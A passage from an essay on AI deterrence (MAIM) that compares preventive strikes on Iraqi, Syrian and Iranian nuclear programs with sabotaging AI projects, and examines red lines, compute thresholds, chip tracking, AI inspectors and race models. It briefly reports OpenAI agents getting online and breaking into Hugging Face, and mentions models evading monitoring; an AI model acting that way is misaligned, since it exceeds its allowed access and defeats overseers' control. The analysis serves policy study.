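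Syria did not retaliate either. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, so President Bashar al-Assad did not have to admit losing a secret reactor or respond publicly. Few foreign leaders condemned the attack.

Al-Kibar is the strongest example in favor of preventive strikes, but it had unusual advantages. The target was a single building in a remote place, and Syria preferred to pretend that it had never existed. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, lists objections that a decision to strike must overcome, including the risk that a strike will escalate into all-out war and the chance that waiting will bring a milder solution, as it did when Libya gave up its nuclear program.

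### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Centrifuges spin uranium gas fast enough to begin separating out the slightly lighter uranium-235, and they break easily at the wrong speed. The plant's control system had no internet connection, so the worm probably got in on USB drives or a contractor's laptop. It made the centrifuges spin too fast, then slowed them almost to a stop, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm, but neither government has officially admitted this.

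Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, and outside analysts think Stuxnet wrecked them. American officials told the Times that the worm had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Some experts doubted that estimate because Iran replaced the machines within months and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, found the Stuxnet worm on an Iranian customer's computers, which kept restarting for no apparent reason. The worm had spread to about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. Over the following months researchers worked out what it was designed to attack. Iran learned that sabotage, not just poor manufacturing, had been breaking its centrifuges, and from then on its engineers knew what to look for.

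Whether the attackers had judged the danger correctly depends on whether they feared Iran's ability to make a bomb or an active weapons program. Natanz could have made uranium for a bomb, and Iran had built it in secret. But in 2007 American intelligence agencies had concluded, with high confidence, that Iran stopped working on weapons in 2003 and continued only with enrichment.

Iran did not give up. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, more than twice as many as before. It also appears to have retaliated in kind. American officials blamed it for cyberattacks in 2012 that disrupted the websites of American banks and erased the data on some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. New sanctions gave Iran another motive, so not all of this was necessarily a response to Stuxnet.

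The 2015 nuclear agreement reduced Iran's nuclear capacity far more than the Stuxnet worm did. Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage, shipped out nearly all of its enriched uranium and let inspectors monitor the rest. Defenders of sabotage can argue that Stuxnet gave diplomats more time to negotiate the agreement. The agreement began to break down after the United States left it in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, not far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons.

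### The strikes on Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025. The United States joined nine days later, with bombs designed to reach targets deep underground. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been running.

Iran's program was more advanced than Iraq's or Syria's had been. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium on the day the bombing started, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), and Iran had little convincing civilian use for it. Iran could probably have made a bomb fairly soon when Israel and the United States attacked. But in March 2025 American intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was not building a weapon, and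 as far as they knew, it had not decided to build one.

Official estimates of the delay conflicted from the start. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said in July 2025 that it was one to two years. The length of the delay depends largely on whether Iran can still get at its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Most of the enrichment work is already done at that level, so if Iran has access to the stock, it needs only a small, quickly built plant to reach weapons grade, and the lost plants matter much less.

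Nobody outside Iran knows whether it can. Iran has not said what happened to the uranium, and Murphy reports that it has let no inspectors into the bombed sites since the strikes. In the quarter before the IAEA's November 2026 board meeting, inspectors in Iran visited only Bushehr, an undamaged nuclear power plant.

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

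Iran and the Western powers blame each other for this. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say that nothing technical prevents inspections. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect and blame the victim, according to the Iranian state outlet PressTV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). On both accounts, inspectors knew more about Iran's uranium before the strikes than they have since.

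The first campaign did not settle the matter, and eight months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The opening strikes, on February 28, 2026, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that attacks in this war have also hit nuclear facilities.

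Further bombing has not accounted for Iran's uranium. In August, ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that experts warned Iran might still have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. Ynet's Hebrew edition added that American intelligence thought the store at Isfahan could still be reached, and quoted experts who believed Iran could make a bomb in less than a year. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) said that a new report in September drew attention to Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site that President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

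It is too early to say whether Iran is now trying harder to build a bomb. *Trump just turbocharged Iran's nuclear ambitions in a big way* (2026), from the partisan site Raw Story, relays a New York Times report that the war may have made an Iranian bomb more likely. A state building a weapon in secret would shut out inspectors, but so might one that only feared another attack, because inspectors' reports would show its enemies which sites had survived.

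Force did bring Iran close to a concession. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in June 2026 on a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium. The talks have since stalled. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) reports that at the start of December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, while Iranian officials promised to force an end to the American naval blockade of their ports.

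Iran has retaliated on a scale that Iraq and Syria never attempted. In June 2025 it fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and attacked an American air base in Qatar. In 2026 it has struck data centers in the Gulf and attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. In August, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that the war was also draining American weapons stocks and political support.

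In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted much of the difficulty. They argued that an attack was unlikely to work because Iran's program was spread over many sites, some possibly secret, and Iran had enough expertise to rebuild quickly. They also thought an attack improbable because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. That changed in 2024, when the two exchanged missile strikes.

### What made the difference

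| Case | Was the danger judged correctly? | Delay | Did the target try harder or hide? | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Partly; Saddam wanted a bomb, but the reactor was poorly suited to making one | Estimates run from none to 15 years | Both | None at the time |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Yes about the reactor, unproven about a weapon | No known attempt to rebuild | Hid the evidence | None |
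| Stuxnet, about 2009 | Yes about the ability, doubtful about the intention | Months to two years | Expanded enrichment | Probably cyberattacks |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Same as for Stuxnet, but much closer to a bomb | Unknown while the uranium is missing | Shut out inspectors | Missiles, and attacks on shipping and data centers |

In her brief, Braut-Hegghammer argues that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is, which could explain much of this pattern. A state that has barely started may give up. One that is halfway to making its own nuclear material may give up or continue, because rebuilding is expensive but the attack gives it a reason to want a deterrent. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild fastest and has the most invested, so an attack may speed it up. In 2011 she named Iran as an example of such a state. Four cases are too few to prove the theory,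 and Syria's civil war may explain its restraint just as well as the bombing does.

The leading AI developers are at the advanced end of this scale. They have the expertise, and in the American case the money and suppliers, to start again. A country trying to build its first large cluster with foreign chips looks more like Syria, and a strike might end its attempt. Yudkowsky's coalition would face roughly this kind of isolated holdout, whereas MAIM is about the United States and China.

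### How an AI project differs as a target

Iran's missing uranium suggests that strikes may fail to eliminate a model's weights. The uranium weighs less than half a ton, and for a year and a half some of the world's best-funded intelligence services have been unable to say publicly where it is. Finished weights are far easier to hide, and they can be copied. Bombs could bury the uranium or make it hard to recover, but not weights stored in several countries. The owner still needs chips to run the model, so an attacker could limit how many copies run at once by attacking those chips, much as the loss of its centrifuges limits what Iran can do with its uranium.

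An attack on a weapons program or an AI project comes too late if the slow part is over. Iraq and Syria lost their reactors before running them, but Iran's enrichment plants had already done most of the enrichment when they were attacked. Bombing a data center after pre-training would be like the attack on Iran.

The nuclear facilities in these cases belonged to governments, while most frontier AI projects belong to private companies. Strikes could be more effective against companies, which have to satisfy investors, insurers and customers and may abandon a site that a government would rebuild for prestige or survival. But the company's government might respond as Saddam did and put the best scientists to work on a larger, secret project with public money. Outsiders currently learn much about AI from company announcements, published research and staff who change jobs. A secret state project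 would cut off much of this information, as Iraq and Iran cut off inspectors' access.

Civilian use of a facility makes its danger harder to judge and an attack on it more harmful. Osirak was legally a civilian research reactor, and people still argue about what Iraq meant to do with it. But a reactor's type and fuel help experts estimate how much plutonium it can make, whereas the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or run a bank's software. Bombing Osirak before it started up killed 11 people but deprived nobody of electricity or medicine, while the Iranian drones that hit Amazon's data centers knocked out banking apps across the region.

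The largest difference between these cases and MAIM is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The statistical finding that the prospect of retaliation does not deter attackers comes entirely from targets without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's history includes only one attack on the nuclear program of a state that already had them, Iraq's failed missile fire at Dimona during the Gulf War. American and Soviet leaders considered preventive strikes on nuclear-armed rivals during the Cold War but never carried them out. MAIM would require the United States or China to be willing to do to the other what Israel did to Iraq and Syria, and no nuclear power has successfully done that to another.

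## Could a rival tell that an AI project had become dangerous?

Governments have misjudged some nuclear programs, even though these have reactors, centrifuges and uranium that inspectors and spies can count. A government trying to deter a dangerous AI project has less to count. It must find the project and judge how capable its AI systems are and how fast they are improving, all while it can still act.

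Barnett and Scher borrow the term "breakout time" from nuclear policy for how long a country would need to advance in secret from a permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. Rivals must detect the advance and respond within that time. Suppose breakout takes six months, a rival's spies need two months to notice it, and its government needs a month to decide and another to prepare a cyberattack. The attack would then be ready two months before the project succeeded. If breakout takes three weeks, the project succeeds before the spies notice anything.

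The project's owner also has to know where the red line is. MIRI's David Abecassis says a red line works only if nobody can do the dangerous thing without crossing it, the other side can see when it is crossed, and each government can explain it clearly to the other. He considers the lack of such a line MAIM's main flaw.

### Four obstacles to watching a rival

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers in August 2025, thinks governments may watch the wrong things. Chips, data centers and computing power are easy to track, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from less data. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations, because its Chinese developer had needed much less money and hardware than its American competitors. Counting hardware can also cause false alarms. Arnold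 imagines China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud computing service and the United States wrongly concluding that China is surging ahead.

Even a spy who stole a new algorithm might not recognize its value. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. In his made-up example, a technique raises efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and 4-fold in a run 100,000 times larger. Someone who saw only the small run would probably dismiss the technique.

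Speed is the next obstacle. Arnold worries that a developer could make a breakthrough and use it before any rival understood what had happened. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff," in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. Foreign spies could miss even much slower progress. Even with full access to its own records, OpenAI took nearly two months in 2026 to get from the first signs that its agents were getting online to the discovery that they had broken into Hugging Face.

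Arnold also expects the work to be spread across many places. At least a dozen American companies develop frontier models, some at several sites, and there are more in Europe. China can monitor American projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, because American companies have poor security and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies help American analysts by publishing many of their models, but have close ties to their government and are probably much harder to infiltrate. China might therefore have better grounds for its threats than the United States.

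A secret project could use chips that don't belong to a well-known AI company. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that the best-resourced AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Most of the rest does ordinary work, but a government looking for a hidden project would have to watch it too.

Finally, spying can provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. An intruder who can see how far a project has progressed can often copy its methods too, and the victim can't tell which the intruder came for. The victim might tighten security in response, which leaves the rival with less information and more reason to worry. It might also spread false information to make its project look less advanced. If the rival discovered the deception, it would have to doubt the rest of its intelligence about the project.

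### A red line at automated research

The clearest red line that Hendrycks and colleagues offer is an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks later described as "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research."

No company is known to have crossed that line, but at least one leading company is approaching it gradually. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

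A foreign government would struggle to tell from this percentage how close Anthropic was to the red line, because it does not measure how much faster research is going. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work, and progress also depends on chips for experiments and on larger training runs.

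A simple model shows why the last steps matter most. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research can then go at most 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast as before:

| Share done by AI | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Increasing the share of research that is automated from 26 to 50 percent makes research less than twice as fast, even though the change looks huge. Going from 90 to 99 percent could make it another ten times faster, though a shortage of chips would probably limit the gain. A rival watching the percentage would see a fairly smooth climb and might miss the point at which the project became dangerous.

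People disagree about how much warning a rival would have once a recursion began. Abecassis notes that some people expect it to go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. But no recursion has ever happened, so for now a foreign government has to guess how long it would have. Davidson wants AI companies to publish their data on algorithmic progress so that people can assess whether a self-sustaining acceleration is coming.

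### Small steps that never justify an attack

Abecassis compares the problem to "salami slicing," in which an aggressor takes what it wants in steps too small to fight over. A state that wanted superintelligence could let AI choose which experiments to run, then write the code, then interpret the results, with a few months between steps. Each step would save money and have an innocent explanation. A rival that had tolerated the last step would find it hard to justify bombing a data center over the next one.

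The word "fully" makes this easier, because a company could keep one employee to approve each day's experiments with a click, and its research would not strictly be fully automated. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably treat this as an evasion, but then the red line would depend on how much the employee really decides, which is even harder for outsiders to see.

Moving the line back to the abilities that make automated research possible does not solve the problem. As Abecassis points out, developers improve their models broadly, so a model built to be the best programmer available will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict how good the next model will be at a particular task. They can also make a finished model much more capable with further training or better software around it, so a model that looked safe in an inspection might not stay safe.

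### Computing power as a warning sign

Hendrycks and colleagues call computing power the most robust tracker of AI capabilities. They cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the computation used to train a model and its performance on standard tests, and they note that the pattern has held as computation grew by a factor of 10¹⁵. But a correlation over such a wide range shows that huge models outperform tiny ones. A government deciding whether to attack has to compare a few leading projects whose computation may differ by less than a factor of ten, and the correlation is much less useful for that.

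In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computation its models took to train. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some strong models. Anthropic now favors a threshold of 10²⁵.

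A training run of 10²⁶ operations could take up only a small part of a data center visible by satellite. About 32,000 H100s could complete it in three months if they worked at 40 percent of their top speed. That is about two-fifths of the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus, but less than 3 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Someone who measured Colossus 2's power supply would learn the largest run it could support, but not whether a small part of it was training the world's best model.

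The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. Another user inferred that covert projects would be easier. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure describes "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more computation. He argued that what matters is how much computation the most dangerous abilities require. MIRI's proposed ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations would still catch a run a hundred times that size, but only if governments were already monitoring nearly all large clusters.

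AI companies have begun to look for a better measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but he sees serious drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

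Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in refinement. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. In another of his examples, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which usually indicates a stronger model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, or put more effort into refinement, which he considers riskier.

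He would also track a model's abilities after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A foreign government couldn't measure any of these from a satellite.

### Strong models that nobody outside can use

Anyone can test a company's public models, but these may lag behind its internal ones. The charts Kaplan published include three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released by early December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model from November.

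Outsiders know about these models because the companies chose to show them on a chart. A government that judged Anthropic only by its products would have missed a model that was already more than three months old. A company may keep a model to itself for longer the more it worries about danger or competition, so a rival is least likely to see the models that concern it most.

A model can do a company's research without being released. For a rival worried about an intelligence recursion, internal use matters more than release. Spies might discover such a model, but they would also have to learn what it could do.

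### Threatening a rival to win inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to fill these gaps with inspections, which rivals are supposed to accept because of the threat of sabotage. Abecassis objects that this is circular. To threaten a response when a rival crosses a line, a government must be able to tell when that happens. If it can't tell without inspections, it needs inspections before it can make the threat that is supposed to secure them.

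He considers whether a state could get around this by threatening targets that are easier to find, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival opens its projects. He thinks this would be unprecedented and that states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws also work despite vague words such as "reasonable." Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), are too vague to deter. But they expect regular talks to make the lines clearer and, if talks fail, a first act of sabotage to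 show the other side that it has gone too far.

The power grid example answers only part of the objection. An attacker can't be sure how much damage would bring retaliation, but the American government would know at once if a cyberattack blacked out half the country. The owner of a secret AI project can hope that rivals won't notice when it becomes dangerous. Vagueness about where the line is may make a government cautious, but it does little to deter one that expects to cross it without being detected.

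Spies give governments some information about rival AI projects before any inspection. A government could use that information to demand an inspection, then treat a refusal as the red line for sabotage or a strike. A refusal is easy to observe but ambiguous, since a company with nothing dangerous to hide still has trade secrets, and its government may have military secrets. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it took Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons, which turned out not to exist.

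### Why most alarms could be false

Even a good detection system can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose that 2 percent of AI projects are dangerous, and that an intelligence agency's alarm catches 80 percent of those but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. For 1,000 projects the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
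|---|---|---|
| 20 dangerous projects | 16 | 4 |
| 980 harmless projects | 49 | 931 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are real. A government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about three times out of four, and any of those attacks might start a war. It would also miss four dangerous projects.

There are far fewer than 1,000 frontier projects, but an agency would assess each one repeatedly. If it reviewed ten projects every month, it would make 120 assessments a year and, with the same percentages, could expect about two correct alarms and six false ones. A cautious president would soon distrust even the correct warnings.

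The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 20 percent of the projects were dangerous, 80 percent of the alarms would be real, so the same alarm would be much more useful late in a race than early on. If the share of dangerous projects stayed at its original level but the agency wrongly flagged only 1 percent of harmless ones, about 62 percent of its alarms would be real. The agency could reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but then it would probably miss more dangerous projects or notice them later. Better information could reduce both false alarms and missed or late detections.

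### Chip tracking and AI inspectors

Governments could start by checking where the chips are. A trusted computer at a known place sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second proves the chip is less than 150 kilometers away. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the method to locate chips to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, enough to identify the country but not the building. They also propose licensing sales, putting tamper-evident cameras in data centers, and programming chips to shut down if someone moves them without permission.

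Unless China agreed to put similar features in Huawei's chips, the system would mainly cover chips designed by American companies. A chip's location also doesn't show how it is being used. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could require authorization before they train models or join a larger cluster. This would make a big secret training run harder, but it would hinder automated research less, because much of that research consists of running existing models.

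Someone has to look inside the data center to find out what the chips are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using an AI inspector, an idea they call "speculative but increasingly plausible." The inspector would read the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating destabilizing new models. The owner could erase its memory before it left.

Both governments would have to trust the inspector. The host would worry that the inspector contained spying software, and the other government would worry that the host was showing it false records or only some of the chips. The inspector would also need a definition of "destabilizing," so the problem of defining the red line would remain.

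Anthropic has begun to publish measurements that suggest what an inspector could look for. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A sudden shift of chips from serving customers to internal research, for example, would be worth asking about. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk teams have. That is a useful precedent, but a company would trust inspectors from a rival government far less than evaluators it chose itself.

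Even friendly experts are finding it harder to measure the abilities that matter for AI research, according to METR's latest review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis would set the red line earlier, at steps that are easier to see, such as producing advanced chips or concentrating chips in large data centers. Few factories can make the best chips, and satellites can watch a data center for months before it opens. A rival would then have much more time to object, negotiate or attack than it would once automated research had begun.

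The disadvantage of an early line is that it also covers harmless projects. A line at data center size would apply to a company that uses AI only to answer customers' questions, and a line at chip production would affect every industry that uses the chips. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of AI's benefits, because it is meant to stop advanced AI from being developed at all.

Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed one regulatory threshold for training computation by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to deal with many models or keep raising the threshold. But raising it would let more dangerous models through as algorithms improve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such thresholds only to pick out models that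 deserve closer study. A regulator can then ask the company for more information, but a foreign government that sees a rival cross the threshold may have no way to investigate further.

The largest data centers in several countries are already big enough to train frontier models, so governments might have to reduce existing capacity. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centers or chip factories to lengthen breakout times, and compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped warships. If AI systems that can automate research already exist, they add, governments might also have to delete them, because even a small cluster could then be enough for a quick breakout. Deletion is much harder to verify than dismantling, which inspectors can watch, because someone could secretly keep a copy of the weights.

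Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines and think that MAIM's inspections could help enforce them. But the earlier the line, the more ordinary AI development both countries would have to give up. If they based the line on data center size, MAIM would start to look like the moratorium that Hendrycks and colleagues rejected as unrealistic.

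## Would the threat change a reckless state's decision?

A government might go ahead with an AI project even if it knows that its rivals can see the project and could disable it. MIRI's David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, based partly on the work of Michael Mazarr, who studies deterrence at the RAND Corporation. Five concern the red line and whether the threat is believable. The other two concern the threatened state's decision. The state must stand to lose more than it would gain, and its decisions must respond to losses and gains.

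Hendrycks and colleagues describe a contest in which the winner dominates the world and the losers face subjugation or extinction. Abecassis argues that such high stakes weaken the threat of sabotage. A government that expects superintelligence to settle who runs the world will put up with a lot of sabotage to get it, especially if sabotage only causes delay. Rivals might have to threaten punishment severe enough to outweigh the value of winning, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which he considers far more dangerous.

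A state can respond to costs and benefits without being perfectly rational. Leaders often dislike risk, and may turn down a gamble that looks good on average if it will probably end in an expensive failure. This makes MAIM more likely to deter them. But fear or ambition could lead them to accept risks they would normally refuse. A government may also hardly notice that it is choosing to race, because private companies do the work and it only has to leave them alone. It may worry that stepping in would spoil its chance of winning.

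### A simple model of the decision

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A state is considering a dash for superintelligence. If *q* is the chance of losing control, *G* the gain from success and *L* the loss the state counts from a disaster, an undisturbed dash is worth:

E = (1 − q)G − qL

If the state holds back, it gets *V*. If it dashes and its rivals disable the project, it loses *C*. Holding back is the better choice when the chance that rivals disable the project exceeds:

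(E − V) / (E + C)

Suppose G and L are both 100, q is 20 percent, V is 10 and C is 20. The undisturbed dash is then worth 60, and the threat deters the state if sabotage has more than a 62.5 percent chance of succeeding. Each of the other rows in the table changes one thing from this case, except the last, which builds on the row above it.

| The state | E | V | C | Chance of sabotage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
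| Counts the catastrophe in full | 60 | 10 | 20 | 62.5% |
| Ignores the catastrophe (L = 0) | 80 | 10 | 20 | 70% |
| Expects ten times the gain (G = 1,000) | 780 | 10 | 20 | 96% |
| Expects a rival to dominate it if it holds back | 60 | −50 | 20 | Over 100% |
| The same, but an attack would cost it 100 | 60 | −50 | 100 | 69% |

The same kind of threat works on both careful and reckless states, but a state that ignores the catastrophe needs a somewhat stronger one.

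A frightened state is much harder to deter. It loses 20 if rivals wreck its project and 50 if it holds back, so it would go ahead even if sabotage were certain. Such a state need not be careless about AI. The one in the fourth row gives full weight to the catastrophe, and it would still go ahead if it thought the dash was as likely to end in disaster as in success.

Rivals can deter the frightened state by making an attack hurt more than domination would, as in the last row, but that requires large-scale punishment. They could also make holding back less frightening. If the state came to expect 0 from holding back, a 75 percent chance of sabotage would be enough to deter it, with no increase in the damage.

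### If stopping costs as much as an attack

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that even a credible threat would deter a state, because the state would lose its AI program whether it halted development or was sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that halting has "essentially the same costs" as being the victim of an attack. In the model, this means V equals −C and the threshold is exactly 100 percent. A state certain to be attacked would be indifferent between stopping and carrying on, and any chance of escaping attack would lead it to carry on.

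Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival is determined to build superintelligence. Threats tied to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, would push the rival toward safer ones. If the rival continued despite the early attacks, refused to talk and protected its project against further attacks, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could justify stronger measures. They also doubt that any state would keep going no matter what if it expected those measures.

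The point about risky methods is the best part of this reply. A state that gives up only the recursion keeps its ordinary AI industry, so it would lose much less by stopping than from an attack on its main data centers. But its rivals would have to be able to tell a recursion from ordinary research and leave the ordinary research alone. If they attacked anyway, the state would have gained nothing by holding back.

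The threat could also make a state hurry. Mazarr worries in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could then prevent the attack. A government that believed this would see speed as protection.

### Sabotage as reassurance

So far the model has covered sabotage only as a threat that a state faces. But a state that can sabotage its rival has less to fear from holding back, because it may be able to stop the rival's dash. This is the strongest reason to think that a *mutual* threat could work where a one-sided threat fails.

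Suppose the two sides are equally good at sabotage and the rival is certain to dash, which is the worst case. A state that holds back gets 10 if it stops the rival and −50 if it doesn't. With the other numbers as before, the threshold falls from an impossible 137.5 percent to about 79 percent. The threat can now deter the frightened state, although 79 percent is a high success rate to expect from sabotage that may only delay a project.

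China can probably sabotage American AI projects more easily than the United States can sabotage Chinese ones, because American projects are easier to spy on and China's data centers are more scattered. If the United States doubted that it could stop China from racing ahead, it would have more reason to fear holding back. It could therefore be harder to deter than China, even though its own projects are more exposed.

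### Would a worse catastrophe restrain anyone?

Researchers have modeled the race in more detail, and some of their conclusions look contradictory. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a state races. It assumes two equally matched states, a winner that takes nearly everything, and a disaster that hurts both sides equally, whoever causes it. It also assumes the race is already under way, so each state expects that if it waits, the other will deploy its system.

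Let *p* be the chance that the system is safe, *I* the cost of building it and *D* the damage from a disaster. A state that waits faces the same risk of disaster from its rival's system, so the damage appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. It prefers to go first once the prize is worth more than:

I / p

If it asked instead whether deployment was worthwhile in itself, the prize would have to exceed:

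(I + (1 − p)D) / p

With a safety chance of 80 percent, a cost of 10 and damage of 1,000, these thresholds are 12.5 and 262.5. The paper calls the range between them the "suicide region," because a state there deploys even though it expects to lose by it. Doubling the damage raises the upper threshold to 512.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the region. The formula for the upper threshold also gives the threshold for a nuclear first strike. In the nuclear case, the danger does restrain a state, because the state can avoid the damage by not attacking.

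Fear of the danger can give a state another reason to race if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a government thinks its system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 percent. Going first then cuts the expected damage by 200, which the paper calls a "saviour premium." That is far more than the cost of building the system, so the government would deploy even if the prize were worthless.

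The model includes no way to stop the rival, which MAIM is supposed to provide. But in the model, a loss that falls only on the state that deploys would still count against deploying. The paper's example is a financial penalty for deploying an uncertified system, and damage from sabotage would work in much the same way. On these assumptions, a threat of sabotage could restrain a state even if the prospect of catastrophe did not.

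### When both sides would rather hold back

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions used to argue for racing, namely that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They conclude that a race would be self-defeating, because it invites attack, makes loss of control more likely, and gives whoever controls the system overwhelming power at home. If the United States won, control by one company or a few officials might replace its democracy.

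They describe the result as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs to one state are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

A state with these payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This low threshold favors cooperation, but it is sensitive to the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

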